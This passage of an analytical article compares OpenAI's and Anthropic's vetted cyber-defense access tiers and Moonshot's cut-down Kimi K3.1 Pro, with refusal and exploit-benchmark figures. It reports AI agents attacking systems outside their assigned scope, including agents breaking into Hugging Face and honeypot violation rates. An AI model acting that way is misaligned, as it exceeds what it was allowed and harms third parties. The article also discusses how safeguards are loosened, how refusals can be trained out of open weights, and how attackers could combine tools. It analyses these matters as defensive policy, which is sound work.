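| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
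| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Daybreak Red therefore includes separately trained models and OpenAI's general models with lighter safeguards. Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can keep using it until OpenAI removes it from the API in February 2027.

Individuals can apply only for Blue at OpenAI and only for Defense Access at Anthropic. But a researcher with Defense Access gets fewer blocks on Anthropic's newest models, while one with Blue normally gets OpenAI's newest models with the standard safeguards. OpenAI restricts access by model as well as by type of work, whereas Anthropic stopped restricting access by model inside its program in October. OpenAI may make exceptions, since *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that it was extending early Astra access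 through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers.

OpenAI doesn't let members use either tier in products for their own customers, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner program. Members also have to switch on the reduced refusals. The switch is off by default in the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, so an approved tester doing ordinary work keeps the ordinary safeguards.

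### Why OpenAI trains separate models

OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that removing the outside safeguards wasn't enough for attack work. It measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no approval | 1.5% |
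| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still refused nearly every request in this test because of its training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get fewer refusals.

Anthropic didn't have this problem with Opus 5.5, whose own refusals are fairly weak. Loosening the classifiers was enough for the model to complete most of its simulated attacks, which helps explain why Anthropic can create a permissive tier without training another model. OpenAI's approach has an advantage for everyone else, because GPT-5.6 Sol will probably refuse a request that gets past the classifiers.

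Special training hasn't made the models better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in ExploitGym, but with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of the same skill. Sol also scored higher on finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long tasks with many steps. So for much of their work, testers may benefit more from the lack of refusals than from extra skill.

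The training also takes time. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has already released GPT-6.2 Astra. Red members have to choose between GPT-6 Cyber and a newer general model with reduced refusals. Anthropic could add Mythos 5.2 to the CVP without first training a security version of it.

### Training a model to stay in scope

The best argument for a separate model may be that its developer can also train it to stay out of other people's systems, which vetting users can't ensure. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set."

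OpenAI tested this with ExploitGym Honeypot, based partly on the July incident in which agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The model gets a difficult assignment, and the services around the target are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when the model had safety instructions.

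This is a large improvement, even if OpenAI's choice of test favors a model that it trained with the same problem in mind. But few customers have the improved model so far. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, while GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval that OpenAI initially gave only to a select group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the limit to fears that the model could be misused. The limit leaves most Red members using GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model that is more likely to attack the wrong system by accident.

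A thief who got into a Red account would have a model that rarely refuses. Like Anthropic, OpenAI relies on identity checks, account security and monitoring to prevent or catch this. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved networks by default, so a thief who copied a key would still have to send requests through the customer's network. This helps protect against resale, because a reseller's customers are scattered across many networks, but it does much less against a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the approved company.

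### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October and published the weights on 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting flaws as training continued. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

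Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

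| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and even that is uncertain. The four percentages match scores of 19, 18, 17 and 7 out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance.

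Attackers can also try more than three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and five attempts would raise the score to about 94%, more than cancelling the cuts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repetition would help less on the hardest ones, but someone running their own copy pays only for the computing each extra attempt uses.

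The effect is probably small because writing an exploit takes much the same skills as fixing a difficult bug. Both require understanding how a large program uses its memory and why it fails. Opus 5 likewise became good at exploits without direct training on offensive tasks.

### Why training matters more when the weights are public

If Anthropic finds a new jailbreak after release, it can retrain the classifiers, close accounts or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user. Moonshot can do this for people who use Kimi through its own service, but not for people who have downloaded the weights and can run the model without classifiers or monitoring. The AI Security Institute warned in its work on the earlier Kimi K3 that open models bring "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

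Moonshot's main chance to limit misuse by people who run the model themselves therefore comes before publication. It can train the model to refuse, but users who control the weights can train the refusals away. A missing skill should be harder to restore, because somebody has to teach it, which takes suitable data and enough computing power to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. But once one person has done it, they can share the result with everyone else.

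*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it wants to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company doesn't aim to make the model harmless, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. For an attacker, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a better comparison than the closed models, which come with classifiers and account bans. It was already free to download and scored slightly higher than the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so by that measure the release added little. If Moonshot had left the data in, K3.1 Pro might have become the strongest of the three.

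Attackers can still do a lot with the capabilities that remain. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the UK and US institutes that tested Kimi K3 judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had directed it and given it network access. Even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as K3.

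Moonshot argues that publishing is still worthwhile because open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't need anyone's approval or have to send details of its unfixed flaws to an outside firm. Neither Moonshot nor a foreign government can switch off its copy. ENISA, the EU agency that lost access to Anthropic's models in June, would have had good reason to value that. Cutting security data also removes some of the benefit to defenders, and Moonshot can't restore the skill for people it trusts, as a vetting program can.

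### Matching the approach to the work

A software company that wants to find and fix flaws in its own source code can do most of that work with a model whose outputs are restricted. The company doesn't need to pass a vetting process, and Anthropic doesn't need to trust it with an open-ended model.

Incident responders and malware analysts can't work this way, because each question they ask depends on the last answer. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue suit them better. Penetration testers need the higher tiers. For their unattended jobs, a model with good results on staying in scope is a better choice.

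Downloaded open-weight models suit organizations that aren't allowed to send data to an outside company or that can't risk losing access suddenly. They are a poor choice against the most capable intruders because they still trail the leading closed models.

These approaches can support each other. Suppose the hospital's software supplier scans the login program with Claude Security and fixes what it finds. The hospital's team uses Defense Access to decide which servers to update first, and hires a firm with Red Team Access to check whether an intruder could still get in. Only the firm needs a model that will write exploits, and it needs one just for the duration of the test.

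Attackers can also combine tools. Moonshot's test starts with source code and a hint, and a finding from Claude Security contains at least as much information as a hint. So a criminal could get the flaw from one product and the exploit from a model that no company can switch off. Restricting outputs works best when the findings concern private code and reach only the people who can fix it.

Developers could still reduce the number of dangerous accounts by giving each customer the narrowest product that meets its needs. Suppose 1,000 companies want Mythos-level help and 900 of them need only scans. Anthropic could then give direct access to only the other 100. If one such account in 100 leaked each year, criminals would get one a year instead of ten, and Anthropic's reviewers would have a tenth as many direct users to watch.
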